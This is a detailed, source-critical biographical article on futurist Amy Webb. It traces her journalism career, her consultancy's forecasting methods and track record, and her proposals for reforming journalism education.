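# Amy Webb: from journalist to founder of the Future Today Institute

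## Who is Amy Webb, and how did a reporter come to found a consulting firm?

Amy Webb is an American futurist, author and consultant. She worked as a reporter in Asia before founding the Future Today Strategy Group (FTSG), which advises companies and governments on long-range decisions. The firm began in 2006 as Webbmedia Group and has changed its name twice. Webb is still its chief executive. She also teaches MBA students as an adjunct professor at New York University's Stern School of Business and has written four books.

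A futurist practises strategic foresight, the structured study of possible futures to make better decisions now. According to NYU Stern's faculty profile, *Amy Webb*, she and her colleagues look for early signs of change, work out what threats and opportunities these create, and write scenarios for clients with a strategy attached. A scenario is a reasoned description of one way the future could go, and Webb is touchy about having it mistaken for prophecy. *Was she right?* (Jacoby, 2017) quotes her as saying "I don't make predictions" before a conference talk, and reports that she forecasts by looking for patterns in data and modelling them. A newspaper publisher who hired a futurist in 2008, for example, would have received a list of technologies to watch, some accounts of how readers might behave if these caught on, and advice for each case, but not the year in which phones would overtake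 print.

Webb calls herself a "quantitative futurist" because, she says, she works from data. *Amy Webb*, the biography on her company FTSG's website, credits her with establishing the field's "foundational methodologies". That claim is questionable, since planners at Royal Dutch Shell were writing scenarios before she was born. Most of the public information about her early career comes from similar biographies, which speakers and authors usually supply themselves.

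### Indiana, Iwate and Columbia

Webb went to Indiana University on a full scholarship to study classical clarinet but left the music programme after a year, according to an author biography reposted by the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap. She stayed at the university and graduated in 1997 in political science and economics. Sources differ in minor ways on the name of the degree. Lubetkin Media Companies (2008), a New Jersey production firm that interviewed her for a podcast, gave it as "political economics", and the NYU profile includes game theory in one place but not in another. In an interview from around 2014 (Sobel, *Amy Webb*), the interviewer makes a larger error, introducing her as a graduate in clarinet performance.

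Webb told Sobel that she had been doing the same thing all along. Learning music, she said, means learning to recognise patterns quickly and interpret them, and her journalism had also been a search for patterns and trends. This is a tidy account, given in hindsight by someone whose firm sold pattern recognition, but she did train in music early, beginning piano at four and studying music theory alongside it.

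After college she moved to Iwate, a largely rural prefecture in northern Japan, where she taught English and wrote freelance articles about technology and pop culture. According to PaperBackSwap's biography, she was also one of the founding anchors of *Furai Iwate*, a weekly local television programme about government and the economy. She passed the second-highest level of the Japanese government's language test. In 2001 she earned a master's degree from Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism.

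### Newsweek and the Wall Street Journal

Webb's biographies agree that she reported from Asia for Newsweek and the Wall Street Journal. It is harder to establish where in Asia she worked, when, and on what terms.

The earliest biography of Webb with a firm date is Lubetkin's, from September 2008. In it, she starts as a reporter in Newsweek's Tokyo bureau and works at the Asian Wall Street Journal in Hong Kong, covering technology, media and culture. The design magazine Print ran much the same account in 2013, with the same employers and cities. In a conflicting version online, she works at the Journal first and then moves to Hong Kong as a staff reporter for Newsweek.

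The Tokyo version is more likely to be right. It is older and more specific, and the Asian Wall Street Journal, the Journal's regional edition, did have its headquarters in Hong Kong. But the 2008 and 2013 biographies probably both came from Webb, in which case they aren't independent and their agreement adds little.

It is even less clear whether she was on staff or freelance. Lubetkin calls her a "reporter" and Print calls her a "reporter/writer." Penguin Random House's *Amy Webb* says only that she "wrote for" the two titles, while PaperBackSwap's version says she freelanced in Iwate and then worked "throughout Asia" for them and others. A staff correspondent could use any of these phrases, but a busy freelancer could use most of them too. None of these biographies gives a start or end date for either job or cites an article, so settling the question would require bylines or confirmation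 from an employer.

Webb finished college in 1997 and, if PaperBackSwap's biography has the year right, returned to the United States in 2004. She therefore spent at most seven years reporting in Asia, and those years also included her time in Iwate and her master's degree. FTSG says she founded the company after "a successful career as a journalist", but that career was short.

### A month without newspapers

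Back in America, Webb taught as an adjunct at Temple University in Philadelphia, wrote a blog called MyDigiMedia for journalists trained in older media, and edited *Dragonfire*, an online magazine of culture and news. According to *Beefin’ up a digital diet*, a profile in the student newspaper The Temple News, she launched the magazine in July 2005. Writers Write's *Drexel University Launches DragonFire* (2005) attributes the launch to the honors college at Drexel, another Philadelphia university, and doesn't mention Webb. *Dragonfire* was free, similar to Salon or Slate, and had no banner advertisements. Student volunteers translated submissions into languages including Russian and Hindi. The magazine has since closed.

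Webb drew wider notice when she gave up newspapers, magazines, radio and television for thirty days and described the result in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. The next day she explained her reasons on NPR, in *What's Lost When You Skip Traditional Media?* (2006). Friends who were editors and writers kept complaining to her about falling circulation and layoffs, and many blamed the internet. Some thought blogs and podcasts were hype that would pass, as the excitement of the mid-1990s had, and that readers would then return to print. Webb suspected this was arrogance, and she wanted to know whether people were attached to the newspaper itself or only to the information in it.

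She took the rules seriously enough to look away from billboards and newspaper boxes in the street. She also broke them within a couple of hours, when she realised that she had been listening to NPR in her car. (PaperBackSwap's biography places the month in 2005. The *Inquirer* article and the broadcast are both from August 2006, and NPR's host called the experiment recent.)

She concluded that she was better informed at the end of the month because she had to draw on more sources, and she especially praised the BBC's website. Local news was the weakest part, since the feeds from Philadelphia's newspapers and broadcasters carried mostly stories about murders and robberies. A caller from Nashville had the same trouble finding anything about his city council. She also admitted that she would miss print if it vanished, because being online all day made her agitated.

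The experiment proves little. It had one subject, a technology enthusiast who carried a BlackBerry and an iPod, and she judged the outcome herself. Much of what she read online came from established news organisations, so the month did not test whether the public could do without them. It did support the narrower point she cared about, that a reader could stop reading the printed paper and still follow the news. She had made the same argument in a video conference with a group of Philadelphia editors and bloggers, telling them, "We need to think of ourselves as information brokers." Journalism That Matters' *The Philadelphia Experiment* (2019), which preserves notes of the session, dates it to July 2007, but the video's file name and the day's news, the sale of the city's big newspapers to local owners, point to 29 June 2006.

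### What Webbmedia sold

FTSG says Webbmedia Group was founded in 2006 to prepare the news and information industry for the future. Around 2014, Webb spoke more loosely to Sobel of "the decade" in which the firm had been advising clients, which would mean it started in about 2004. But NPR introduced her in August 2006 only as the editor of *Dragonfire*, and 2006 fits better with the other evidence.

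Her complaints on the radio that month come close to a business plan. She said that journalists had been the first to report on new technology but were the last to use it. A national paper such as the *Washington Post* could afford a large online staff, most of them programmers by her recollection. Smaller papers had a harder time. She began to say that they lacked the resources, then corrected herself and said that they had them but were not spending them on this. A publisher that was losing readers and unsure which gadget or website mattered might well pay an outsider for advice. The outsider would need to know both newsrooms and software, and Webb could plausibly claim to.

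Lubetkin's 2008 biography describes Webb as a consultant who adapted technologies to solve problems in journalism and journalism education. In its first years the firm charted every new mobile phone and its specifications for clients. The chart ran to six pages, and Webb told Sobel that by about 2014 it would have needed more than fifty. *It's my 100th post!* (Webb, 2018), a column for the International Journalists' Network, explains how she kept up, and despite its date it seems to describe her working day in about 2010. She subscribed to 160 news feeds, some of them in Japanese, and took notes as a beat reporter would, but in a spreadsheet, where she gave each new tool or industry change a tag, a date and a link so that she could search for it later.

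By 2013 the firm was offering newsrooms more services. Webb told the American Press Institute that it published a free monthly report and gave companies monthly and quarterly briefings. It also advised publishers on tailoring news to individual readers and on new templates for stories that people might one day get from devices without screens. When it assessed a small paper's competitors, it looked beyond other local news outlets. Webb argued that readers have limited spare time, so a local paper's real rival might be something like Evernote, a note-taking app.

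Webbmedia also made executives score each new product against a set of questions before deciding whether to adopt it. Webb told Sobel that executives became captivated by the newest app and either bought in at once or froze. She claimed that all but one of the firm's recommendations had been right. The exception was its advice that iPhones would use near-field communication, the short-range radio behind contactless payment, which the firm had since dropped in favor of Bluetooth. Apple then put a near-field chip in the iPhone 6 in September 2014, so the original advice was correct but early, and the switch to Bluetooth was the mistake.

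Time Inc., American Express and the City of Chicago, often named in accounts of the firm's early days, were not clients at the start. All three come from descriptions of its work in about 2012 and 2013, after it had expanded its consulting in 2010 to social media, mobile networks and computing. For the first years, PaperBackSwap's biography lists only categories of client, such as television networks, national newspapers and journalism schools.

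Webbmedia's later work went well beyond newspapers. According to the Online News Association's *Amy Webb*, a speaker biography for its 2013 conference, the firm worked with American Express on the future of credit cards on mobile phones and with Time Inc. on content for computers without screens. Chicago wanted to rethink its public libraries for an age of e-readers and home computers. Webb's team found that libraries counted little besides loans and visitors, which missed much of what a modern library does. The team drew up 80 performance measures, partly to help find new partners and funding. Webb argued that a library is harder to close when it has figures to show its worth.

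### Knowledgewebb and Spark Camp

The newspaper crisis also led Webb to start a second business. In *Knowledgewebb is Power*, Moran (2010) describes how Webb saw former colleagues lose their jobs in 2008, including staff of the *Rocky Mountain News* in Denver (though the paper did not close until February 2009). Many had spent their whole careers in newsrooms and lacked the technical confidence to freelance or change fields. Webb ran a free online class on topics such as setting up a home office and using social networks, and more than a hundred people took part.

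Knowledgewebb, the training site that grew out of it, charged $129 a year for everything. Webb disliked rivals that drew in desperate people with a joining fee and then billed them for each useful lesson. Members got more than 150 lessons, live chats, a discussion board and access to coaches, and by 2010 the site was aimed at small-business owners as well as journalists. Moran reported that it had trained tens of thousands of people, and Webb put paying membership in the "multiple thousands". Two thousand members would have brought in about $258,000 a year, a useful sum for a young consultancy, but Webb is the only source for the membership figure.

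In 2011 Webb also co-founded Spark Camp, which Print described as a non-profit, invitation-only working group that gathered people from media and technology once a quarter. Her co-founders included Amanda Michel, an editor at the Guardian's American edition who had earlier worked at ProPublica and the Huffington Post. The organisers set out to "engineer productive collisions of talented people", in the words of Design Matters, an interview programme that featured Webb and Michel. Its subjects later widened from media to business, government and society, much as Webbmedia's client base did.

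### The yearly talk

Webb's most lasting platform was her session at the annual conference of the Online News Association, a professional body for digital journalists. She sat on its board for a time, and in September 2008 she co-chaired the conference in Washington and gave a talk on ten technology trends in journalism. She returned every year with a new list.

The first list included Twitter, then two years old, as a tool for reporters. The choice was not obvious when most American adults still read printed newspapers. Jacoby cites a Pew survey from December 2008 in which 65 per cent did so and 6 per cent read news on a mobile phone. Looking back in 2017, he found all ten of Webb's trends in use "in one form or another". After examining five more closely, he judged her "more right than wrong".

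Cloud computing was a clear success, and the *New York Times* and the BBC had adopted parts of the "semantic web", a way of labelling online information so that computers can connect it. Opinion on QR codes was split. WiMAX, a wireless broadband standard, had lost out to LTE. Jacoby counted WebOS as a faded success because Palm's phone software of that name survived in smart televisions, but Palm didn't unveil that software until January 2009, after the talk. Webb may have meant an operating system that runs inside a web browser. Survival in some form is also a weak test of a forecast, since a newsroom that had equipped its reporters for WiMAX would have had to start again. Jacoby was also writing about one of the association's star speakers for its own student newsroom.

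For the talk's tenth anniversary that same year, Webb brought a separate report with 75 trends for journalism and media alone. Previously, she had picked the relevant trends out of a general report. She also put all her work online for anyone to download because she was worried about the news business. She told the audience that what was coming was "going to fundamentally alter journalism", according to the ONA Student Newsroom (2017). The talk was in its twelfth year in September 2019, when Webb was also scheduled to run a workshop for journalists on mapping their own scenarios, according to the Online News Association's *Amy Webb* page for that conference.

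## What does her firm do, and how does its forecasting method work?

By the time of her tenth talk to the Online News Association, Webb's firm had a new name and mostly different customers. According to FTSG, Webbmedia Group became the Future Today Institute in 2016 after expanding beyond news and information, and it set up a practice for insurers and financial companies the same year. In FIPP's *Focus on behaviour, not technology, to identify emerging trends*, an interview with the magazine publishers' association from late 2017, Webb said she was advising Fortune 100 companies, government agencies and the military. (She also traced the firm to a research lab on the future of news that she founded in 2003, which may be why she sometimes makes it older than its official start in 2006.)

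Clients mostly want help with large decisions that are hard to reverse. In a 2024 article for the World Economic Forum, Webb wrote that the firm had advised insurance executives on long-term underwriting, investment-bank chiefs on acquisitions, and drug companies on which treatments to pursue, but she named none of them. The one client she does name is Schibsted, a Norwegian media company that built a digital advertising business before the internet could ruin its print one. She told Masters of Scale, a business podcast, that Schibsted saw this threat coming in the 1990s. The company's success illustrates the value of foresight, but it began years before Webb had a firm.

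The institute became the Future Today Strategy Group on 3 March 2025. In *Our Next Chapter*, Webb (2025) explained that companies which once planned a decade ahead now planned only a quarter or two ahead, while foresight teams worked too far from daily decisions to influence them. She wanted to reunite planning and foresight, and the new name made "strategy" visible to clients. It also put the firm in more direct competition with the big management consultancies, which Webb said it consistently outperformed, though she gave no figures.

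### Six steps from the fringe to a strategy

Webb explained the firm's method to the public in *The Signals Are Talking*, which came out in December 2016. The method has six steps, four for finding a trend and two for deciding what to do about it.

A story Webb tells about newspapers helps show how the steps work. In *How to Do Strategic Planning Like a Futurist* (Webb, 2019), an article for the Harvard Business Review, she recalls leading a 2001 meeting of American newspaper executives who wanted to forecast their business as far as 2005. Webb told them about a phone she had been using in Tokyo, on Japan's i-mode service, that could go online, make purchases and take photographs. She asked what would happen when the parts became cheap. The executives saw little value in planning for a market that was years away. Webb told FIPP that she created her model about 15 years before 2017, which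 was probably after this meeting, so what follows applies the steps in hindsight.

The first step is to search the fringe, where hackers, academics and engineers are trying things out, and map the activity there. In 2001, an American publisher's map should have included phone users in Tokyo.

In step two the team looks for patterns, using a checklist called CIPHER: contradictions, inflections, practices, hacks, extremes and rarities. The firm's guide to its methods, *2022 Tech trend*, defines a contradiction as opposing forces at work at the same time. An inflection is a major turning point. "Practices" covers new challenges to established ways of working, and "hacks" covers uses that a product's maker never intended. Extremes are attempts to push something to its limit, and rarities are oddities that seem to fit nowhere. The i-mode phone would have counted as an inflection because it combined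 a camera with an internet connection. It also challenged an old practice, because until then people had needed a publisher to get a photograph to a mass audience.

The third step is to ask sceptical questions that separate a trend from something merely trendy. Webb's favourite example is Foursquare, an app whose users collected badges for "checking in" at bars and shops. She told Masters of Scale that many people mistook the badges for the trend, when the lasting change was that phones and social networks could now locate their users. Asking the same questions in 2001 would have separated i-mode from cheap connected cameras, the only one of the two to catch on in America.

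Step four is to estimate when the trend will arrive and whether that timing suits the organisation. O'Reilly, summarising a 2017 article by Webb, notes that the estimate takes into account outside events, such as a change of government or a natural disaster, that could speed up or delay the trend. The executives had skipped this step by choosing 2005 in advance. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, so it would have fallen outside their plan even if they had forecast it perfectly.

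In step five, the company writes scenarios, sorts them into probable, plausible and possible, and develops a strategy to match. One scenario might have had readers paying for news by phone. In another, people would post their own pictures elsewhere and advertisers would follow. In step six, the company "pressure-tests" the strategy by asking, for instance, whether its own people have confidence in it. A publisher might also have asked whether its plan would work if phone companies kept most of the money.

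The example fits the method neatly because everyone already knows the outcome. In 2001 the same map would have held dozens of other gadgets, and the six steps include no rule for choosing among them, so two careful teams could follow the method and choose different trends. Webb concedes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Flare and Focus of Successful Futurists* that most patterns come to nothing and that futurists have to watch, wait and test.

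In her main case in the book, Uber, Webb takes the method much further from the evidence. Crampton (2017), in *Why is it so hard to predict the future of technology?*, describes how she follows the taxi company's rise, tracks its acquisitions and arrives at a scenario in which Uber has automated every part of farming by 2040. The step from taxis to logistics is easy enough, but getting from there to farming takes several more guesses, each of which makes the whole chain less likely. Uber sold its self-driving-car division in 2020, so if anything it is further from automating farming now than when she wrote. Crampton found the scenarios plausible on the page but doubted that any system could cope with events as chaotic as those of 2016.

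*The Signals Are Talking* (2016) attracted wide notice, including a *New York Times* review by Kevin Roose that paired it with *Whiplash*, by Joi Ito and Jeff Howe. Kirkus Reviews thought it a useful guide. Publishers Weekly was much harsher, counting three rules, six instructions, ten sources of change and two acronyms and calling the result "a tangle of vague truisms". Its reviewer did like Webb's accounts of why past inventions had succeeded or failed. In the newspaper story, too, her method is most convincing in retrospect.

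### From six steps to ten

Webb's 2019 article began with a manufacturer that had named its plan "Strategy 2030" before starting work on it. Nothing specific was due to happen to the company in 2030, but the executives liked the round number, and it gave them a feeling of control. Webb proposed that they replace the timeline with a cone that is narrow at the present, where a company has good evidence, and wider further into the future, where it has less. Her example is a maker of golf carts that could one day build small driverless vehicles to deliver medicine and groceries.

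| Part of the cone | How far ahead | What a company does | What the golf-cart maker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 12 to 24 months | Redesigns products, finds new customers | Studies start-ups and labs, audits its own skills |
| Strategy | 2 to 5 years | Sets priorities, moves money and staff | Changes budgets, hires, looks for partners |
| Vision | 10 to 15 years | Directs research and investment | Decides what kind of company it wants to be |
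| Systems-level evolution | Beyond that | Tries to shape its industry | Works on traffic rules and on paths and entrances for the carts |

The company works on all four parts at once, and the point of the cone moves forward as time passes. This is a useful change from the method in the book, where a team estimates when a trend will arrive and plans around that date. With the cone, the team can start cheap research now without knowing the date. The golf cart example is less persuasive. Webb thought the manufacturer's experience with fleets would give it an advantage over technology companies, but the hard part of making a driverless cart is getting it to drive itself. Nuro, one of the start-ups she named as a rival, stopped building its own delivery vehicles in 2024 to concentrate on licensing its software.

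Webb revised the method a second time in January 2024, in another Harvard Business Review article, *Bringing True Strategic Foresight Back to Business*. She complained that foresight had been reduced to speeches, workshops and flimsy scenarios. The version on the World Economic Forum's site has ten steps.

The first two steps are to detect signals, now with help from AI, and to score trends for momentum, direction and power to disrupt. The list does not include CIPHER. The team then groups the strongest trends into large themes and sorts its uncertainties under headings such as regulation, economics, ethics and wild cards. In the fifth step, it combines trends and uncertainties into hypotheses. For this, Webb suggests a two-by-two matrix, which crosses two uncertainties to give four futures, and Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with varied inputs to show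 the range of outcomes. Scenarios are the sixth step. In the next four, the company looks for its strengths and weaknesses in each scenario, settles on a strategy, carries it out, and measures the results before starting again.

Most of what Webb added concerns management. The book had one step after the scenarios, and the new version has four, which is consistent with her complaint that companies admire scenarios and then ignore them. She says scores should rest on data such as market activity, but she gives no formula or worked calculation, so a reader could not reproduce a score. Her example in the article is a bank that earns fees by helping households rent out the idle computing power in their televisions and washing machines. Buyers probably wouldn't pay much for a washing machine's computing power, and the ten steps don't require the team to check for demand before it writes the scenario.

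### The report and its funeral

The firm published many of its trends for free in the annual Tech Trends Report. FTSG dates the first edition to 2008. Some accounts give 2007, but the edition numbers match the firm's date. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, called that year's edition the 11th, and Webb launched the 18th in 2025 at South by Southwest (SXSW), the festival in Austin, Texas, according to SXSW's *Featured Session* (2025).

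The 2017 edition of the firm's trends report covered 159 trends. Future Today Institute's *2018 Tech Trends Report* (2018) covered more than 225, including asteroid mining, flying taxis and smart bras, and Webb advised readers not to attempt it in one sitting. By 2021 there were more than 500, and the firm split them into 12 volumes, according to NISO's *2021 Tech Trends Report Released From Future Today Institute* (2021). The last edition, in 2025, ran to 1,000 pages.

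In *What it means to be a futurist*, Ryssdal and Bodnar (2016) quote Webb as saying that the firm had to rewrite about 40 per cent of the forthcoming edition after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Politics affects technology, and revising was better than ignoring that. But Webb distinguishes trends from fads by their persistence, and one election should not have upset so many trends.

In October 2017, Webb put her tools online along with her findings. *Download all of futurist Amy Webb's work on Saturday* (Murray, 2017) reports that she was tired of having the same conversations with news executives. She said she had yet to build a model in which news organisations "as we know them today" survived another 15 years on their present course. Her survey that year had found that three in four people running newsrooms never planned for the long term. Giving the tools away also suits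 a consultancy, since companies that find them hard to use may hire it to help.

Webb ended the series in March 2026 with a mock funeral at SXSW, wearing a Grim Reaper's cloak. According to Harris (2026), in *SXSW 2026 day four*, the University of Texas marching band stormed the stage partway through to introduce the replacement. Webb told Masters of Scale that the world was changing so fast that a static report was out of date on publication, and that the firm had known the 1,000-page edition would be the last. She had been reading Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described how capitalism destroys old structures as it creates new ones, and decided to apply the idea to her best-known product.

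The replacement, the Convergence Outlook, is also a downloadable report, so it will age too, but it studies convergences instead of individual trends. Webb defines a trend as a single lasting direction of change. A convergence happens when several trends interact with each other, or with something like a war or a new law, and produce something new. One of her examples is programmable biology, where AI and new ways of writing genetic material could together change medicine, farming and even concrete. Another is the "post-search internet", in which people ask a chatbot instead of looking through Google's links. Her evidence in the interview was that her father-in-law, who is in his eighties, had done this on a Google phone.

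Webb told her interviewer that for a trend to become a convergence, the result has to be "net new". That test is hard to apply in advance because nobody can inspect the result yet. The idea was also less of a break from her earlier work than the funeral suggested. In the 2018 report, she had already told organisations to look for connections between trends instead of following them one by one. For example, she thought Walmart should watch gene editing because drought-resistant crops might change how it buys food.

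### Did Webb found the field?

Most of the "foundational methodologies" that FTSG credits to Webb are decades older than her firm.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios about nuclear war in the 1950s and later took the technique to business and government. RAND researchers also developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. At Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s, Pierre Wack used scenarios to prepare managers for a sharp rise in the price of oil, which came in 1973. Igor Ansoff, a scholar of corporate strategy, argued in 1975 that companies should respond to "weak signals" before the evidence was complete. Steps one and five of Webb's method have clear precedents in this work. Futurists were also drawing cones, and sorting futures into the possible, plausible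 and probable, by the 1990s.

In the MIT Sloan article, Webb calls futures studies "an established academic discipline" and takes her preferred definition of forecasting from Joseph Voros, an Australian scholar who published it in 2001. In her 2024 article, she says that companies in the 1980s and 1990s combined strategy with foresight and quantitative models, the combination her firm now sells. A 2018 review of her book *The Signals Are Talking* on Autonomous State, a blog about government and technology, faulted the book for passing over earlier methods such as Delphi.

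She can reasonably claim credit for CIPHER and the order of her steps, and she has brought foresight to many executives who had never heard of Kahn or Wack. That makes her a populariser with a method of her own, which is respectable but not foundational.

### The end of the smartphone

Her best-known forecast with a date attached is about the smartphone, and its wording has changed. Two days before her October 2017 talk, she said the beginning of the end would come within ten years. In the talk, she said that in ten years people would still do everything they then did with a smartphone, but "we just won't have a smartphone there" (Murray, 2017, *The future is in our hands, Webb says*). The following March, the firm announced that 2018 was the beginning of the end. By October 2023, she expected both smartphones and screens to die out by 2031, according to Capital Brief's *Futurist Amy Webb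 on AI, Big Tech*. In its 2018 report, the firm had expected screens to survive in foldable and scrollable forms.

These are different forecasts, and some are much safer than others. "The beginning of the end" could describe almost any year in which sales were flat. The version from the talk is specific enough to test, and with less than a year left it is almost certainly wrong, because smartphones are still everywhere. The 2031 version could still come true, but its deadline is four years later and it adds a harder condition. Her forecast about voice was more accurate. In the same 2017 talk she said that people would soon talk to machines instead of typing, and many now do, although plenty still type.

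In 2016 she told Ryssdal and Bodnar that she had never expected Google Glass to sell and was far more interested in Magic Leap, a secretive start-up developing headsets that lay digital images over the real world. She was right about Google Glass. Magic Leap sold few of the headsets it released in 2018 and turned to business customers in 2020.

A handful of cases and Jacoby's friendly review of her ten trends from 2008 are not enough to establish a success rate. A single edition has included more than 225 trends, so some were bound to come true. A fair score would have to cover the whole list, with a date and a test of success set in advance for each trend.

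Webb has sometimes come close to providing this. *2018 Tech Trends For Journalism Report*, a blog post that collects extracts from her work and from coverage of it, includes a talk to designers of online training in which she gave three scenarios chances of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. Forecasting researchers can grade such numbers with a Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated chances and what happened, so a lower score is better. Webb would score 0.375 if the middle scenario came true and 0.875 if either of the others did. Someone who gave all three equal chances would score 0.667 in every case. But her middle scenario was that the audience would feel inspired and do nothing while AI went on developing without values, and she set no date for it, so nobody could say for certain whether it had happened.

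Webb usually replies that she forecasts and does not predict. She told Nokia that there are far too many variables for prediction and that "the math doesn't work out". On this view, a scenario is meant to improve decisions, and a company can benefit from preparing for a future that never comes. This is a good defence of scenarios, but it does not cover a flat statement that smartphones will be gone by a certain year, which listeners will reasonably take as a prediction whatever the speaker calls it. Webb has since given up part of the distinction. In her 2024 article, she wrote that telling a chief executive that a scenario is a "forecast, not a prediction" only causes confusion, and that a scenario is ultimately "a form of prediction".

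## What has she done at Harvard, at NYU and as an adviser?

Webb was still running Webbmedia when she went to Harvard as a Visiting Nieman Fellow in the 2014–15 academic year. The Nieman Foundation for Journalism is best known for bringing journalists to the university for a full academic year. In 2012 it also began inviting people to work on a particular project for up to 12 weeks. Lipinski, the foundation's head, explained in *New Knight Visiting Nieman Fellows* that not every good journalist could spare a year, and that many people changing the news were developers or entrepreneurs. Dalton (2015), in *Advancing Journalism Innovation, One Fellowship at a Time*, described the full fellowship as an investment in a person and the visiting fellowship as an investment in a project.

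Webb was one of six visiting fellows that year. The Nieman Foundation announced that she would write a plan for reforming journalism education, and that she had already developed seven areas for change and a set of measures for judging the results. In her report, published in August 2015, she listed six areas and explained why the measures would not be enough.

### Three retirements and an act of God

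Webb (2015) begins *How To Make J-school Matter (Again)* with a lecture on the ethics of digital cameras that she attended at Columbia in autumn 2000. She had just arrived from Tokyo and thought the class should discuss photographs from readers, who would all have camera phones within five years. The professor replied that nobody would print such poor pictures, but Webb was right about the phones. The story is close to her account of the newspaper executives of 2001, and its details vary between versions. In *A Blueprint for How to Make J-School Matter (Again)*, an excerpt that the foundation's magazine ran before the full report, she takes a camera phone from her pocket and photographs the class. In the August version she only makes the argument.

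With a research assistant, she compared requirements, courses and staff at 68 degree programmes, 41 of them undergraduate. She also interviewed 33 people and surveyed academics and media workers. The survey is the weakest part of the evidence, because she recruited people through the Online News Association, social media and prominent contacts, and does not say how many responded. Fewer than a quarter of the media workers thought a journalism degree was necessary, but they may not have been typical of the industry. Over half of the academics asked about their own university's degree said a journalist could do without it, which is more telling because academics have an interest in saying the opposite.

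Webb had expected to recommend abolishing tenure and rewriting the curriculum. Midway through the project she decided that the problem was journalism departments' lack of standing in their universities, not tenure. They raised little money, their research had few readers, and their professors rarely became provosts or presidents. They also needed cameras and software, which made them more expensive than an English department. This made it hard for them to get new courses through the many committees that had to approve them. When Webb asked what redoing a whole curriculum would take, one respondent wrote, "Three retirements and an act of God." Many schools took so long to add interactive graphics that their students graduated with skills in Flash, a program that newsrooms were already dropping.

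She drafted the measures she had promised in a list like the one for Chicago's libraries. They included graduates' employment after one, five and ten years and the number of patents from research. Then she realised that a department could collect all of this and still gain no influence, because administrators look at tenured professors, research and income. She printed part of the list anyway, for departments to use internally.

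Accreditation was slow too. It could take a school three to seven years, using standards that were already at least a year old when the school began. Some respondents wanted to scrap the accrediting council. Webb preferred to keep it because other departments respect accreditation, and to add a voluntary second certificate for schools with strong applied research and digital teaching. Her model was LEED, the American certificate for environmentally friendly buildings.

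### The degree she proposed

Webb's new degree had 12 required courses in general subjects and 11 in journalism, followed by two semesters of full-time work in a newsroom run by the school. Students would take two economics courses, statistics, cultural anthropology, programming and a history of Silicon Valley. International politics would replace foreign languages at many schools, because Webb, who is bilingual, thought most students could not become fluent in four semesters. The degree required no natural science course, which is an odd gap in a program meant to prepare reporters for technological change.

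The idea for the newsroom came from Eric Newton, a former adviser at the Knight Foundation, who had long argued that journalism schools should work like teaching hospitals. Students would publish local news, partly to replace community papers that had closed. They would rotate through editorial, business, production, marketing and management, and Webb wanted them to spend equal time in each. Over two 15-week semesters, that would give each student six weeks in editorial, a short time to learn local reporting.

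Webb's curriculum also doesn't fit within the usual number of credits. An American bachelor's degree usually takes about 120, and the accreditation rules she cites required 72 of them to be outside the major, which left 48. Her 11 journalism courses, at three credits each, would use 33, leaving 15 for the newsroom and all electives. Fifteen credits is a normal load for one semester, and she wanted two. Webb says that accreditation requirements would have to change, but not by how much.

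Her advice about software has held up better. In March 2015, many journalists were excited about Meerkat and Periscope, two apps for broadcasting live video from a phone. Webb was too, but she told schools to teach real-time storytelling and its ethics instead of a particular app. Both apps have since closed, but live video is now common.

### How educators answered

Published replies from journalism educators are hard to find, which is surprising given that Webb's plan would rebuild their degrees. Four academics read early drafts, but Webb had interviewed all four for the project, so they were hardly outside critics. She also argued in *Journalism Education Reimagined*, a discussion on the It's All Journalism podcast, that universities should be doing the best research on the future of communications.

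Educators had objected to an earlier open letter from the Knight Foundation calling for reform. Adweek's *Educators* reports that Linda Steiner, then president of the main association of journalism professors, thought schools were too varied for a single model. The same objection applies to Webb's plan. She acknowledged the variety and limited her plan to undergraduate programmes that met accreditation standards, but she still gave them all the same list of courses.

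Some evidence also counts against her picture of professors trailing behind newsrooms. Nieman Reports' *Rewriting J-School* describes a Poynter survey in which educators were more likely than working journalists to think graduates needed multimedia skills and an understanding of computer languages. But educators can value a skill without teaching it well, and Webb's complaint was mostly about the teaching.

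A biography of Webb published by Elevate, a Canadian technology festival, says her Harvard research won a national Sigma Delta Chi award. The Society of Professional Journalists gives these awards, and its *2019 Sigma Delta Chi Award Honorees* includes a research category, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed. The society's list of winners for work published in 2015 would show whether it is true.

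FTSG's biography of Webb now calls her "a former Nieman Fellow" and says her research there "included AI, information systems, human decisions and behavior". The Nieman Foundation's magazine, Nieman Reports, calls her a Visiting Nieman Fellow. Her project was about journalism schools, which FTSG's description does not make clear. The foundation's announcement of the project did not mention AI, but her finished report discusses it briefly. She includes machine learning as an elective and suggests that universities study how AI might predict what news a reader will want.

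### Teaching executives and MBA students

From 2007, Webb lectured on emerging technology in Columbia's Sulzberger program, in which news executives spend a year working on a particular challenge with help from business professors and consultants. She had also been an adjunct at Temple, the University of the Arts in Philadelphia, the University of Maryland and the University of Tokyo. In 2014 she offered a free eight-week online summer course for journalism professors who wanted to catch up with technology.

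"I am not an academic," Webb wrote in the Harvard report. She added that schools had approached her about four dean's positions in two years, and it worried her that they would consider someone with so few academic qualifications.

Her main teaching post since then has been at NYU's Stern School of Business. In August 2015 she listed NYU only as one of the universities where she gave lectures. By 2016 she was an adjunct professor at Stern, teaching a course on the future of technology, according to that year's Online News Association biography. FTSG says she has taught there "for the past decade", so she probably started in the 2015–16 academic year.

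The course later became Strategic Foresight and Predicting the Future of Technology, though Webb says she doesn't make predictions. According to NYU Stern's *Stern Solutions Faces of Change*, MBA students spend the first half of the semester learning her method, which includes trend research, quantitative modelling and scenario planning. In the second half, they apply it to a real problem for an outside organisation. JP Morgan, PayPal and New York Public Radio have taken part.

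Alexia Victor, a part-time student who worked at TikTok, was on a team advising a4, the advertising arm of the cable company Altice USA. Privacy rules were changing, and a4 needed to know how it could keep identifying the people who saw its advertisements. The team collected signals with the client, then picked out the main uncertainties. The discussion was rather tame until someone from a4 suggested advertisements in people's dreams, delivered through brain implants. After that, Victor said, everyone became more inventive. The students produced five scenarios, ranging from one that suited a4's current position to one that would be extremely hard for the company.

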